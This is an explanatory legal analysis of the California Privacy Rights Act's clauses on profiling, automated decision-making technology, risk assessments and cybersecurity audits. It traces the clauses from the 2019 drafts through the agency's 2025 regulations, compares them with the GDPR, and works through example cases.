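# The profiling and automated decision-making provisions that Californians for Consumer Privacy wrote into the California Privacy Rights Act

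## Who wrote the provisions and how they changed between drafts

California voters passed the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 (CPRA) as Proposition 24 in November 2020. It amended the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce rules under the amended law. Two paragraphs in the CPRA's long list of required rules concern automated evaluation of people and the risks of handling their data. One, the ADMT clause, requires regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which the statute does not define. The clause also covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person, such as predicting their performance at work or future health. The other, the risk clause, requires regulations on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

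Neither clause obliges a business to do anything until the agency has written the regulations. The sponsors' first draft, from September 2019, instead put a duty to disclose certain profiling in the statute itself. By November, they had replaced that duty with a requirement for regulations. Much of the later trouble over what the agency may regulate stems from that change.

### The sponsor and the two initiatives

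Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, founded the campaign group Californians for Consumer Privacy and was the official proponent of both its ballot measures. He later sat on the agency's board, where he objected to its early drafts of the ADMT rules. In California, citizens who gather enough signatures can put a statute of their own to a popular vote. A qualified initiative therefore gives its proponent leverage over legislators who would rather have a law they can amend later. According to Ballotpedia News' *Californians could vote on ballot initiative expanding consumer information law* (2019), Mactaggart gave $3 million to the campaign for the first measure, which qualified for the 2018 ballot, and withdrew it after negotiations with the state Legislature, which passed a revised version as the CCPA.

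The CCPA gave Californians the right to learn what a business had collected about them, to demand its deletion and to stop its sale, but it set no rules for automated decisions.

Fifteen months later Mactaggart filed again. He gave two reasons that day in *A Letter from Alastair Mactaggart*: some of the world's largest companies had made weakening the CCPA a priority, and technological tools had evolved to exploit people's data "with potentially dangerous consequences." The second reason comes closer to profiling, but it is broad and does not explain any particular clause.

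The first reason needs some qualification, because companies pushed hard to amend the CCPA in the 2019 session but won rather little. AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA* counted more than a dozen bills to amend the law, of which fewer than half passed both houses. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019) reported that none of the privacy bills that reached the governor would have made broad changes to the law. One bill that failed would have strengthened it by giving consumers wider rights to sue. Mactaggart was concerned about future sessions, and an initiative made sense because the Legislature has much less freedom to change a law that voters have passed. State Senator Bob Hertzberg, who had worked with Mactaggart, told the Los Angeles Times that the new measure "has the benefit of everything we've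 learned."

### Whom the law covers, and who fills in the details

The CCPA protects "consumers", which it defines as California residents, whether or not they have ever bought anything from the business. Employees and job applicants have had the law's full protection since January 1, 2023, when a temporary exemption expired.

The law applies to for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three tests. The first is annual revenue above a threshold, originally $25 million and $26.625 million since January 2025. A company also qualifies if it buys, sells or shares personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households in a year, or if it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The law does not cover government bodies, most nonprofits, or much of the information that federal laws on medical records, banking and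 credit reports already govern. This last exclusion matters for profiling because hospitals and lenders make many of the automated decisions that people care about most.

A statute can impose a duty on these businesses directly, such as deleting a consumer's data on request, or it can order an agency to write regulations on a subject. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and adopts a final text, which binds businesses much as the statute does. But a California agency has only the power that a statute gives it, so a regulation that goes beyond the statute or conflicts with it is invalid. When the order is short and general, the agency decides more, and its opponents have more room to argue that it has exceeded its authority.

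### The September draft

The state Attorney General's office received the first draft, No. 19-0017, titled the California Privacy Rights and Enforcement Act of 2020, on September 25, 2019. At the time, the CCPA gave oversight to the Attorney General. The draft already provided for a new regulator, which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA 2.0* (2019) described as an independent executive agency, but it did not leave profiling to that regulator.

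Section 1798.110(c)(6) required a business to disclose whether it was profiling people to determine their eligibility for lending, housing, insurance, admission to education, employment or health care, and to give information about the logic involved. Section 1798.130(a)(5)(C) tied disclosure to profiling with a "significant, adverse effect" on the consumer, and defined "adverse". Inside Privacy's contemporary summary, *New Ballot Initiative Seeks to Redo the CCPA*, describes profiling "reasonably expected" to have certain results, which suggests that a business would have had to estimate the effect of its profiling in advance.

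Under this draft, a large property company that used a program to score rental applicants on their personal information would have had to disclose that it profiled people to decide who gets housing. It would also have had to explain the logic of the scoring. But the draft gave applicants no right to opt out of such decisions.

The explanation would also have been general, because the duty was placed in section 1798.130(a)(5) of the CCPA, which sets out what a business must put in its online privacy policy. Every reader would have seen the same notice. An applicant could have learned from it how the program handled applications in general, but not how it had handled her own.

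The September draft was narrow but definite. It named the fields it covered, set a threshold of harm and specified what businesses had to publish. A company's lawyers could have begun work on it the day after the election. They could also have looked for ways around it, such as arguing that a higher insurance premium is not "adverse", or that a score does not "determine" eligibility if a clerk glances at it. Courts and the agency would have had to settle such disputes, but the disputes would have been about particular words in the statute.

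### When the duty disappeared

Mactaggart filed two revised versions that autumn. *New California Ballot Initiative Contemplates Stricter Privacy Requirements*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, dates Version 2 (No. 19-0019) to October 2 and Version 3 (No. 19-0021) to October 9. Mactaggart then amended Version 3. The cover letter for the amendment (No. 19-0021A1) is dated November 4, and the Attorney General's office stamped it as received on November 13.

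The change from duty to delegation happened between October 2 and the November amendment. The Perkins Coie note, written after October 9, still lists disclosure of "profiling" among the measure's main features, so the duty probably survived into Version 3 and was removed only in November. This evidence is modest, because a firm summarizing three filings in two weeks may well have worked mainly from the first.

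In the amended text of *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (Mactaggart, 2019), submitted to the Attorney General, the table of contents entry for the section on access rights ends with a "Right to Know If Businesses Are Using Personal Information". This wording appears to be left over from a longer phrase. The heading of section 1798.110 as enacted does not include it.

The risk clause was in the measure by November 2019. The sponsors circulated the November text for signatures, and sponsors cannot revise an initiative once circulation begins, so the same text went to the voters.

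### What the November text put in its place

The amended measure dropped the six fields, the "significant, adverse effect" test and the definition of "adverse". Its ADMT clause instead requires regulations on access and opt-out rights with respect to ADMT, including profiling. The access right lets consumers ask what a business holds about them or does with their information, and the opt-out right lets them tell a business to stop a given use. The amended measure kept one element of the September draft, the requirement that a business's answer include information about the logic involved.

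The change was partly a retreat, but it also strengthened the provisions. It added an opt-out, which is a stronger right than any notice. Access was also a gain, because a business answering a consumer's request has to say something about that consumer's case, while a privacy policy can stay general. Because the clause had no list or threshold of harm, it could in principle cover profiling that the September draft did not, such as the profiling behind targeted advertising.

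The change made the right to refuse automated decisions less certain. The rental applicant in the earlier example would gain a right to refuse the scoring program only if the agency wrote a rule that covered it, and only from the date the agency chose. The clause does not specify which decisions count or how large a part a machine must play in them, so the agency had to decide. Its regulations apply to a "significant decision" in fields such as lending, housing and employment, much the same fields that the sponsors had listed in September 2019 and then removed.

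The effective date also changed. The Perkins Coie note gives it as January 1, 2021, but under the November text most of the act became operative only on January 1, 2023. The sections that create the agency and order the regulations took effect at once, so that the agency could start writing the regulations before most of the new rights existed.

Other changes had little to do with automated decisions. *CCPA 2.0*, a summary of the revision from the legal news service JD Supra, lists a new duty for businesses to disclose how long they keep data, and an extension to 2023 of the exemptions for employees and for communications between businesses. Mactaggart also cut the words "and Enforcement" from the act's title.

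### "Maximizing" and "strengthening"

The sponsors also revised the statement of purpose. The September draft set the goal of "maximizing consumer privacy." The November text, which became law, changed this to "strengthening consumer privacy, while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation." It also states that privacy and useful new products are not necessarily incompatible, and that strong privacy rights give companies a reason to invent products that protect privacy.

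Unlike many statements of purpose, this one has some legal force, for two reasons. First, the Legislature can amend the CPRA by a simple majority only if the amendment is consistent with the stated purposes and furthers them. Second, the sentence about business and innovation governs how people should "implement" the law's rights and duties, so in practice it is directed at the agency. If "maximizing" had stayed in the text, the agency would have had a clear instruction to choose a broad rule over a narrow one. Under the final wording it must consider the cost to business, though "giving attention to" is a weak phrase and does not set a limit on that cost. Another section requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Supporters of wide ADMT rules and supporters of narrow ones can therefore both quote this text.

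The statement gives almost no guidance on automated decisions. The twelve findings that open the November text cover the sale of data, unreadable privacy policies, children, security breaches and advertising. The only profiles they mention are the "detailed profiles of their individual interests" that advertising companies build. The statement does not mention lending, housing or insurance decisions, though the purpose clause states that employees' privacy interests should also be protected, with allowance for how their position differs from a customer's.

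In his cover letter to the November amendment, Mactaggart does not explain why the sponsors replaced a duty with a delegation. He approves the amended text and declares it "reasonably germane to the theme, purpose, and subject of the Initiative", the wording that the state's Elections Code requires. The general motives he gives in his September letter, corporate lobbying and dangerous new tools, would fit either draft.

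### The vote and the new numbers

The petitions carried the Attorney General's official title and summary, *Amends Consumer Privacy Laws. Initiative Statute* (2019), which covers the new agency's assignments in one sentence: "Requires adoption of substantive regulations." The sponsors could start collecting signatures on December 17, 2019, as the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2019) announced, and needed 623,212 valid ones. They submitted more than 900,000 in early May 2020, according to Law360's *Advocates Push Ahead With New Version Of Calif. Privacy Law* (2020).

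Proposition 24 passed that November with 9,384,625 votes in favor (56.23%) and 7,305,431 against, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. It is hard to infer voters' views on automated decisions from that margin, because the measure was more than fifty pages long and addressed them in one sentence.

As passed, the risk clause was paragraph (15) of Civil Code section 1798.185(a) and the ADMT clause was paragraph (16). They are now paragraphs (14) and (15), because in 2024 the Legislature passed Assembly Bill 3286, which removed paragraph (5) and moved every later paragraph up by one. Paragraph (5) had required regulations adjusting the law's dollar thresholds for inflation, and the bill let the agency make that adjustment without a full rule-making. A reference to "1798.185(a)(15)" therefore means cybersecurity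 audits and risk assessments in a document from before 2025, and automated decisions in most documents written since.

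## What the law says about profiling and automated decisions

The ADMT clause is 54 words long, and the definition of profiling it depends on is barely longer. Both follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general privacy law, so closely that the sponsors almost certainly worked from it. The GDPR lets people refuse only a limited class of automated decisions, but the sponsors did not copy the words that set those limits. That omission led to many of the questions the agency later had to answer.

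### The definition of profiling

The text that Mactaggart submitted, now section 1798.140(z) of the Civil Code, defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal information" used "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". It names nine such aspects: performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behavior, location and movements.

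"Any form" includes simple processing, so a formula in a spreadsheet can qualify, as can a neural network. The nine aspects are examples because they follow the words "in particular", so using a program to estimate someone's intelligence would also be profiling, though intelligence is not on the list.

The words "to evaluate" narrow the definition further. A payroll program processes personal information automatically, but it only calculates what the company owes. If the company ran the same records through a program to predict which workers were about to quit, it would be profiling them.

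The definition of profiling also covers only the processing of "personal information," which under the statute excludes deidentified data and publicly available information, such as government records. A landlord's program that read only court records would arguably fall outside the definition, although its conclusions about a tenant could still be personal information.

The phrase "as further defined by regulations," which has no European model, lets the agency refine the definition of profiling. The definition doesn't require a decision or any harm, so a business can be profiling people even if it never acts on the result.

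### What the sponsors took from European law

| Subject | GDPR | California statute |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of profiling | Article 4(4): automated processing to evaluate personal aspects, with nine examples | Nearly the same wording and the same nine examples; the agency may define the term further |
| Explanation | Article 15(1)(h): "meaningful information about the logic involved", plus the significance and expected consequences for the person | The same phrase about logic, plus the "likely outcome" for the consumer |
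| When a business owes the explanation | At least for decisions that Article 22 covers | Not stated |
| What a person may refuse | Article 22: a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A business's use of ADMT, without either limit |
| Exceptions to the refusal | Decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or to which the person has explicitly consented | Not stated |

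Article 22 sets the main limits in the European scheme. The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a person took a real part, and the requirement of legal or similarly significant effects excludes trivial ones. An automatic mortgage refusal meets both conditions, while a film recommendation fails the second. The California clause has neither limit, so on its face it could cover partly automated or trivial decisions.

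The omission may have been deliberate. Anyone copying from Articles 15 and 22 would have seen the limits, so a court could infer that the sponsors wanted a broader law. But the clause only orders regulations, so the drafters may have left the limits for the agency to set. The statute's statement of purpose also favors compatibility with privacy laws in other jurisdictions, to the extent that this advances consumer privacy and business compliance.

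According to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the agency's final regulations exclude decisions that a qualified person reviews, which brings them closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions.

The California text is weaker in one respect than its model, Article 22 of the GDPR, because it depends on the agency's rules, while Article 22 gives people a right directly. Article 22 also generally lets people demand human intervention and contest the result when a business relies on the contract or consent exception.

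### What the ADMT clause leaves open

The statute has 37 lettered definitions, including "homepage" and "household", but none for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). National Law Review pointed out this gap when the agency's draft rules appeared. Without a definition, the term could cover only software that makes the final decision, or any tool that influences it. The Legislature amended the section again in 2025, in a bill to maintain the state's legal codes, but did not add a definition, as the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) shows.

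The words "including profiling" make the clause's scope harder to determine. If all profiling counts as automated decision-making technology, the clause covers evaluation that leads to no decision, such as a store's private guess that a customer is pregnant. On a narrower reading, profiling counts only when it is part of making a decision. The rest of the clause supports the narrower reading, because it requires information about the logic of "such decision-making processes", which implies that there is a decision to explain. Article 22 of the GDPR also supports it, because it treats profiling as one kind of processing on which a decision can be based.

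Commenters warned the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) that repeating the phrase in its regulations would cause confusion. The CPPA disagreed in its published reply because, under the statute, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) includes profiling. That is accurate, but it does not establish whether all profiling is included. The question matters less under the final regulations, because their ADMT duties apply only to significant decisions.

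The clause also doesn't specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being automated. This matters because human review can be very cursory. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, cite a ProPublica investigation of the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a system for rejecting claims. The text could be read to cover only decisions with no human role, in which case Cigna could have argued that its doctors' involvement exempted the system. It could also be read to cover every decision that a computer assisted, including one made by a manager who checked a single figure on a screen.

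The clause does not list fields, and the definition of profiling does not supply such a list. The nine aspects in the definition describe what a business evaluates about a person, not what it decides. For example, a lender and a shoe shop may both want to predict someone's economic situation.

The hardest question is whether the clause creates a right to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) at all. Section 1798.120 gives consumers the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their information, and section 1798.121 lets them limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data or precise location. Section 1798.135 prescribes homepage links for both rights, but the statute has no comparable section or link for ADMT.

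The California Chamber of Commerce therefore told the agency that the clause is a "narrow grant of authority" to clarify how existing rights apply to automated decision-making technology (CalChamber, 2025). Under that reading, a person could stop a company from selling the data a scoring program uses, or limit the program's use of sensitive information, but could not refuse to be scored.

This reading has some support. The right to limit sensitive information already restricts some profiling, because it applies when a business uses the information to infer a person's characteristics. The sponsors also gave other rights their own sections but did not do so here.

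But the clause refers to opt-out rights "with respect to" a business's use of ADMT, and neither existing opt-out is about that. Paragraph (4) of the same list already requires rules for the two existing opt-outs and cites their sections by number. If the ADMT clause covered only those rights, its reference to opting out would add very little. The wider reading seems better, though a single clause in a list of regulations is an odd place to create a new right.

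### What the clause adds to the access right

The access right has its own section, 1798.110, which lets a consumer request the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about her. Assemblymember Kevin Kiley asked the Attorney General whether this included conclusions that the business had reached by itself, which was less obvious.

In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), Attorney General Rob Bonta and Deputy Attorney General Susan Duncan Lee concluded that a business must disclose certain inferences it holds about a consumer. The statute's definition of personal information includes inferences drawn "to create a profile about a consumer", and the opinion's examples include "homeowner" and "likely voter". The business must disclose such an inference if it was drawn from the kinds of information that the statute lists and the business used it to predict something about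 the person. Public records count as a source, even though the business need not hand over the records themselves. The duty applies whether the business bought the inference or produced it.

Kiley's letter had suggested that a business does not "collect" what it generates internally. Bonta and Lee answered that the right covers information collected about the consumer, not only information collected from her. They added that a business that looks up a nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has not made an inference that it must disclose.

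The opinion interprets the CCPA and adds that the CPRA's amendments do not change its conclusions. But the amended section 1798.130 requires businesses to deliver the specific pieces of information "obtained from the consumer", and the opinion does not discuss that phrase, which could weaken its reasoning. The same section also requires disclosure of personal information collected "directly or indirectly", so the conclusion probably still holds. An Attorney General's opinion does not bind the courts, though they usually give it weight.

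If the opinion is right, a rental applicant can already find out that a landlord's program scored her 41 out of 100, but not why or what the landlord does with that score. This is because the CCPA, according to Bonta and Lee, requires disclosure of the algorithm's "individualized products" but not the algorithm itself. The ADMT clause would add information about the program's logic and the likely outcome for her, which is appropriate if she asks before the decision. If she asks afterwards, the 2025 regulations require the business to disclose the actual outcome, a clarification that Gedye and colleagues welcomed.

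### Meaningful information and trade secrets

A full explanation of how a scoring program works could reveal its design to a competitor. The ADMT clause does not mention trade secrets, but paragraph (3) of the same list requires the agency to write exceptions for them, intended to keep businesses from having to disclose them in response to consumer requests. The risk clause ends with a provision that "nothing in this section" shall require a business to divulge trade secrets. Read literally, "this section" means all of section 1798.185, including the ADMT clause, though the provision's position suggests that the sponsors meant only risk assessments.

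The requirement of "meaningful" information weighs against broad trade secret claims, since a business that could call every factor a secret would have nothing left to explain. Bonta and Lee set some limits on such claims. A business can't simply assert that information is a trade secret. It must prove that the information has economic value because others do not know it, and that the business has made reasonable efforts to protect it. Nobody had shown the Attorney General a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. But Bonta and Lee accepted that an algorithm might be one, and explaining the logic behind a score reveals much more about the algorithm than disclosing the score does.

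The agency resolved the conflict largely in favor of businesses. Under the 2025 regulations, a business must notify people before it uses ADMT for a significant decision and must answer their access requests. It may leave trade secrets out of both the notice and its answers, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). It may also withhold certain information related to security, fraud prevention or safety.

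Gedye and colleagues asked the agency to delete the trade-secret exemptions. They pointed out that the notice has to describe only how the technology processes personal information to make the decision, which categories of information affect its output, and what type of output it produces. None of this requires a company to reveal code or model weights, and a vendor would give any serious buyer the same information in a sales pitch. They also warned that companies could abuse the exemptions, noting that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, had cited trade secrets to hide its use of other companies' machines. The agency made no further substantive changes after that round of comments.

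Their objection is strongest on the notice. Paragraph (3) protects trade secrets in responses to consumers' requests, but a business has to give the notice whether or not anyone asks, so paragraph (3) did not require the agency to extend the exemption to the notice. The agency had much less choice about applying the exemption to access responses.

In theory, consumers should lose little through the exemption, because a business would struggle to prove that general information of this kind is secret. But the business first decides whether the exemption applies, and a consumer cannot sue to challenge that decision because the statute allows private suits only over certain data breaches. She would have to persuade the agency or the Attorney General to take up her case.

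### Decisions that the exemptions remove

The exemptions in the enacted law exclude many of the decisions that the sponsors named in their first draft, whatever "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) turns out to mean.

In lending, the statute exempts personal information that a business collects or uses subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which is the federal law on financial privacy, or its California counterpart. It also exempts activity that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, including a lender's permitted use of a credit report.

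The credit-reporting exemption extends well beyond loans. It covers information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", the sort of information that tenant-screening and background-check companies sell. The CCPA usually won't apply to a landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a report, but it probably will apply to one who computes a score from the applicant's own form, even if the two scores look alike to the applicant.

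The statute exempts medical information covered by California's medical confidentiality act and patient data covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. For insurers, the agency may apply only those CCPA provisions that protect consumers better than the Insurance Code does, and the state's Insurance Commissioner keeps control of rates and pricing. Many school and college admissions decisions fall outside the law because public bodies or nonprofits make them.

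Most of these exemptions cover data rather than whole companies. For example, a bank that evaluates its own job applicants has no financial-privacy exemption for their résumés. CPPA's early drafts repeated the data exemptions in the definition of a significant decision, but the agency removed them as unnecessary because the statute was already "reasonably clear". The regulations therefore include decisions about financial and healthcare services as significant decisions, although the statute exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals use to make them.

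Employment is the largest remaining field. Until January 2023, the law exempted information that an employer used solely in the context of a person's job or application, though employers still had to give notice when they collected it and people could still sue over data breaches. Employers must now answer workers' access requests like any other business. The statute also forbids employers to retaliate against workers or applicants who use their rights.

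### Four cases under the statute alone

Suppose a program ranks 800 résumés for a recruiter. This is profiling because the program predicts performance at work, and no exemption applies unless the ranking draws on a background-check report. An applicant can ask the employer for her rank because it is an inference about her. The agency's power to let her refuse the ranking depends on whether the program counts as ADMT when the recruiter makes the final choice. The program counts if "including profiling" covers all profiling. If the clause requires an automated decision, the answer may depend on how the recruiter works, since a recruiter who reads only the top twenty has let the program reject the other 780. Hiring software can also be wrong in ways that an applicant would never guess. Gedye and colleagues describe a test by journalists in which a program from the startup Retorio changed its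 assessment of an applicant when she put on glasses or a headscarf.

A shop that recommends products from its own sales records is also profiling, because it predicts customers' preferences and interests. Customers can't stop this by opting out of the sale or sharing of their data, because the data never leaves the shop. Gedye and colleagues argue that the ADMT clause covers this kind of advertising and that the agency should have let people opt out of it. The definition of profiling supports them, but choosing which products to display is a decision only in a weak sense. Also, when the sponsors addressed targeted advertising directly, they limited the opt-out to data about people's activity across different businesses. They probably didn't mean to remove that limit in a clause that never mentions advertising. The text allows the agency to include or exclude advertising, and its final regulations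 exclude it.

A bank's loan model that approves or refuses applicants without human review is the clearest automated decision of the four, but it is the one the statute is least likely to cover. The model evaluates an applicant's economic situation and reliability, and its result can determine whether someone buys a home. But for an ordinary personal loan, federal financial privacy law covers the application and federal credit-reporting law covers the credit report, so the CCPA gives the applicant neither an explanation nor an opt-out. A sole trader who borrows for her business might have a better claim, because the federal financial privacy law protects only people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes.

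Whether sorting customers in a spreadsheet counts as profiling depends on the purpose of the sorting. Using a formula that estimates how much each customer will spend next year is profiling because it predicts behavior, while sorting by surname is not, because it evaluates nobody. If the business then offers a discount only to the top hundred customers by estimated spending, the decision is arguably automated, since the word "technology" doesn't exclude simple tools. The agency took this view in its early draft rules. *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, the copy in AGORA, gives the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to terminate, and treats it as a use of ADMT.

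## What the law says about risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

The ADMT clause covers what consumers can ask of a business, while the risk clause requires businesses to examine their own practices whether or not a consumer asks. The risk clause also applies more broadly, since a company that never automates a decision can still handle personal information in a risky way.

### The wording of the clause

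The risk clause requires regulations for businesses whose processing of personal information "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security". These businesses must perform a cybersecurity audit every year, and the agency must define the audit's scope and set up a process to ensure that audits are "thorough and independent". They must also submit a risk assessment to the agency "on a regular basis", in which they state whether the processing involves sensitive personal information and weigh the risks to consumers' rights against the benefits, whether those go to the business, to consumers or to anyone else, including the public at large.

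The clause does not define "significant risk". For risks to security, it requires the agency to consider the size and complexity of the business and the nature and scope of its processing. It lists no factors for risks to privacy, so the agency had almost complete discretion to decide which businesses must do a risk assessment.

Read literally, the statute requires both an audit and an assessment from any business whose processing creates either kind of risk. The agency's final regulations separate the two, requiring an assessment for a significant risk to privacy and an audit for a significant risk to security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). A mid-sized employer that lets software reject job applicants may therefore have to do an assessment but not an audit.

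The clause mentions neither ADMT nor artificial intelligence. It covers either one only if the California Privacy Protection Agency judges that a particular use of it is risky. The agency found that using ADMT for significant decisions presents a significant risk to privacy, and it restated that finding in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to the second round of public comments.

### Can the agency forbid risky processing?

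The assessment's goal under the clause is "restricting or prohibiting" the processing if the risks to the consumer's privacy outweigh the benefits. The clause does not specify who would restrict or prohibit it.

The law attaches the goal to the assessment, which the business carries out, so the most natural reading is that companies should drop processing that fails their own test. But the business has to send the assessment to the agency, which would have little use for it if it could never act on it. The agency may also adopt additional regulations that further the act's purposes, and the sponsors stated a purpose this specific in only a few places.

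Under the GDPR, which the sponsors otherwise followed closely, a company whose assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority, which has an express power to ban the processing. The California clause has no consultation step, no procedure for issuing an order and no standard for deciding when risks outweigh benefits. It is hard to believe that the sponsors meant to let the agency shut down a line of business based only on the word "goal". A general rule against processing that does more harm than good would be easier to defend, because it would set a standard for everyone rather than overrule one company's assessment.

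The agency proposed such a rule in November 2024. Section 7154 of that draft prohibited a business from engaging in any listed activity if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. In the final version, the CPPA retitled the section "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and replaced the prohibition with the statute's own wording of the goal. It called the change a clarification and did not concede that it lacked the power to impose the prohibition, so no court has had reason to decide the question. The agency could instead rely on section 1798.100 of the statute, which requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. An assessment could be good evidence that a use fails that test.

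### Who must audit, and when

InfoLawGroup's *The Essential CA Privacy Update Series Part 3* sets out the audit thresholds, which are based on the preceding calendar year. A business must complete a cybersecurity audit if it earned at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or if it had revenue of $26.625 million or more and processed either the personal information of 250,000 consumers or households or the sensitive personal information of 50,000 consumers.

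The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, objected that the audit rule was not confined to significant risk. The objection has some merit, because a game publisher with 250,000 Californian accounts can meet the thresholds even if it holds little more than screen names and email addresses, and however well it protects them. But the clause requires the agency to consider size and scope, and revenue and the number of consumers are reasonable measures of both, though the thresholds include no separate measure of "complexity". The agency made no substantive change to the thresholds after November 2024.

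What it changed was the schedule. The proposal had no staggered start, while the final rules give smaller businesses longer, as National Law Review tabulates:

| Annual gross revenue | First audit covers | First audit report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2028 | April 1, 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 2029 | April 1, 2030 |

The statute calls for "independent" audits, but a company may use its own employee as the auditor. Under the November draft, an internal auditor would have reported to the board of directors, which would also have evaluated the auditor and set the auditor's pay. Businesses opposed this, and the agency gave those duties to an executive who has no direct responsibility for cybersecurity. The auditor still doesn't report to the manager whose work is under review, though both may answer to the same chief executive.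 The agency kept other safeguards. The auditor can't rely mainly on management's assertions, and an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the business did not try to influence the auditor's decisions.

The final regulations also require somewhat less thorough audits than the draft did. They list components of a security program, such as staff training and controls on account access, and the auditor assesses the ones that apply. The final text dropped the draft's requirement to explain each component left out. The audit report needs to describe only the weaknesses that the auditor thinks increase the risk of a breach or of losing access to the data. But the agency refused a request to treat the use of a recognized cybersecurity framework as compliance, because following a framework is not the same as having an independent audit. A company can reuse an audit based on the federal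 NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 if that audit meets all the regulations' requirements.

The agency receives a certificate that the audit took place. Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026) notes that the regulations do not expressly require the business to submit the report itself. Both the business and the auditor must still keep the relevant documents for at least five years.

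### Which activities require an assessment

For risks to privacy, the agency chose a list of activities over numerical thresholds. Any business subject to the CCPA owes an assessment if it does one of the following:

- sells or shares personal information;
- processes sensitive personal information, apart from certain routine personnel uses;
- uses ADMT for a significant decision;
- uses automated processing to draw inferences about job applicants, workers or students from systematic observation of them;
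- uses automated processing to draw inferences about people from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a healthcare facility, food pantry or place of worship;
- processes personal information that it intends to use to train certain technologies.

The first item alone covers many companies, since "sharing" includes passing data to others for targeted advertising. The November draft also included advertising based on a company's own customer data, and profiling through systematic observation of places open to the public, such as shopping malls and cinemas. According to Metaverse Law, businesses had complained that regulating their own advertising as ADMT went beyond Proposition 24. The agency removed both items.

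### Training AI on personal information

The training item changed more than any other on the list. California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) defined artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, with large language models as an example. The draft required businesses to complete a risk assessment before using personal information to train AI or ADMT that was *capable* of certain uses, including making significant decisions, identifying people, generating deepfakes and operating generative models. Because a general-purpose language model can do so many things, this test would have covered almost any developer that trained one on personal information.

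Under the final test, a business must conduct a risk assessment if it intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or similar technologies. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that training alone no longer triggers the separate ADMT duties, such as offering an opt-out.

The regulations define "intends to use" to include permitting others to use the technology in that way, or marketing it for that purpose. A developer that advertises its model to lenders as a way to approve loans therefore meets the definition, even if it built the model as a general tool. A developer that trains a chatbot and plans no such use falls outside the training item, but it may still owe an assessment if it trains on other people's private emails or text messages, because the statute treats their contents as sensitive personal information.

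The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence from the regulations. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms "AI" and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the definition of automated decision-making technology covers any technology that replaces human decision-making, including AI. That answers the concern about labels, but the agency dropped its earlier draft's coverage of generative models and deepfakes.

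### What the assessment contains and what the agency sees

A business must complete the assessment before it starts a listed activity. It must identify its purpose in specific terms, the categories of information involved, how long it will keep the information and what it will tell consumers. It must then identify the benefits, possible harms and safeguards, and decide whether to go ahead. If the business uses ADMT for a significant decision, the assessment must also cover the technology's logic and how the business will use the output.

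The final regulations distinguish the assessment from the "risk assessment report", which is the written part that the government can demand. The report must cover everything above except the benefits and the harms. A business must still identify both, but it no longer has to write them down.

Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) connects this change to a free-speech objection that at least one member of the agency's board had raised in public. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and a company's view on whether its own product does more harm than good is closer to opinion than to fact. The objection grew stronger in August 2024, when a federal appeals court held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that a similar duty in a California children's privacy law was probably unconstitutional. That precedent may not apply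 here, because the children's privacy law made companies give their views on harmful content, while these assessments concern the handling of data. The CPPA instead said it made the change to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time".

The agency gave the same reason for most of its other cuts. CalChamber had argued that the draft regulations as a whole went beyond the statute and conflicted with its exemptions. The draft required the assessment to cover things that the clause does not mention, such as the quality of the personal information and how each safeguard would address each harm. The agency dropped both requirements. It probably did not have to, because the clause introduces one of the assessment's contents with "including", which suggests that the list is open.

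The stronger legal criticism may now be that the rules require too little. The clause requires businesses to submit "a risk assessment", and the November draft would have made them file abridged ones. Under the final rules, a business files only its contact details, the number of assessments it conducted or updated for each listed activity, the categories of information involved and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency argues that this is enough for it to monitor compliance and write the public summary that the statute requires, but the filing does not include the assessments themselves. The agency or the Attorney General can request the full reports, and a business then has 30 calendar days to produce them, up from 10 business days in the draft.

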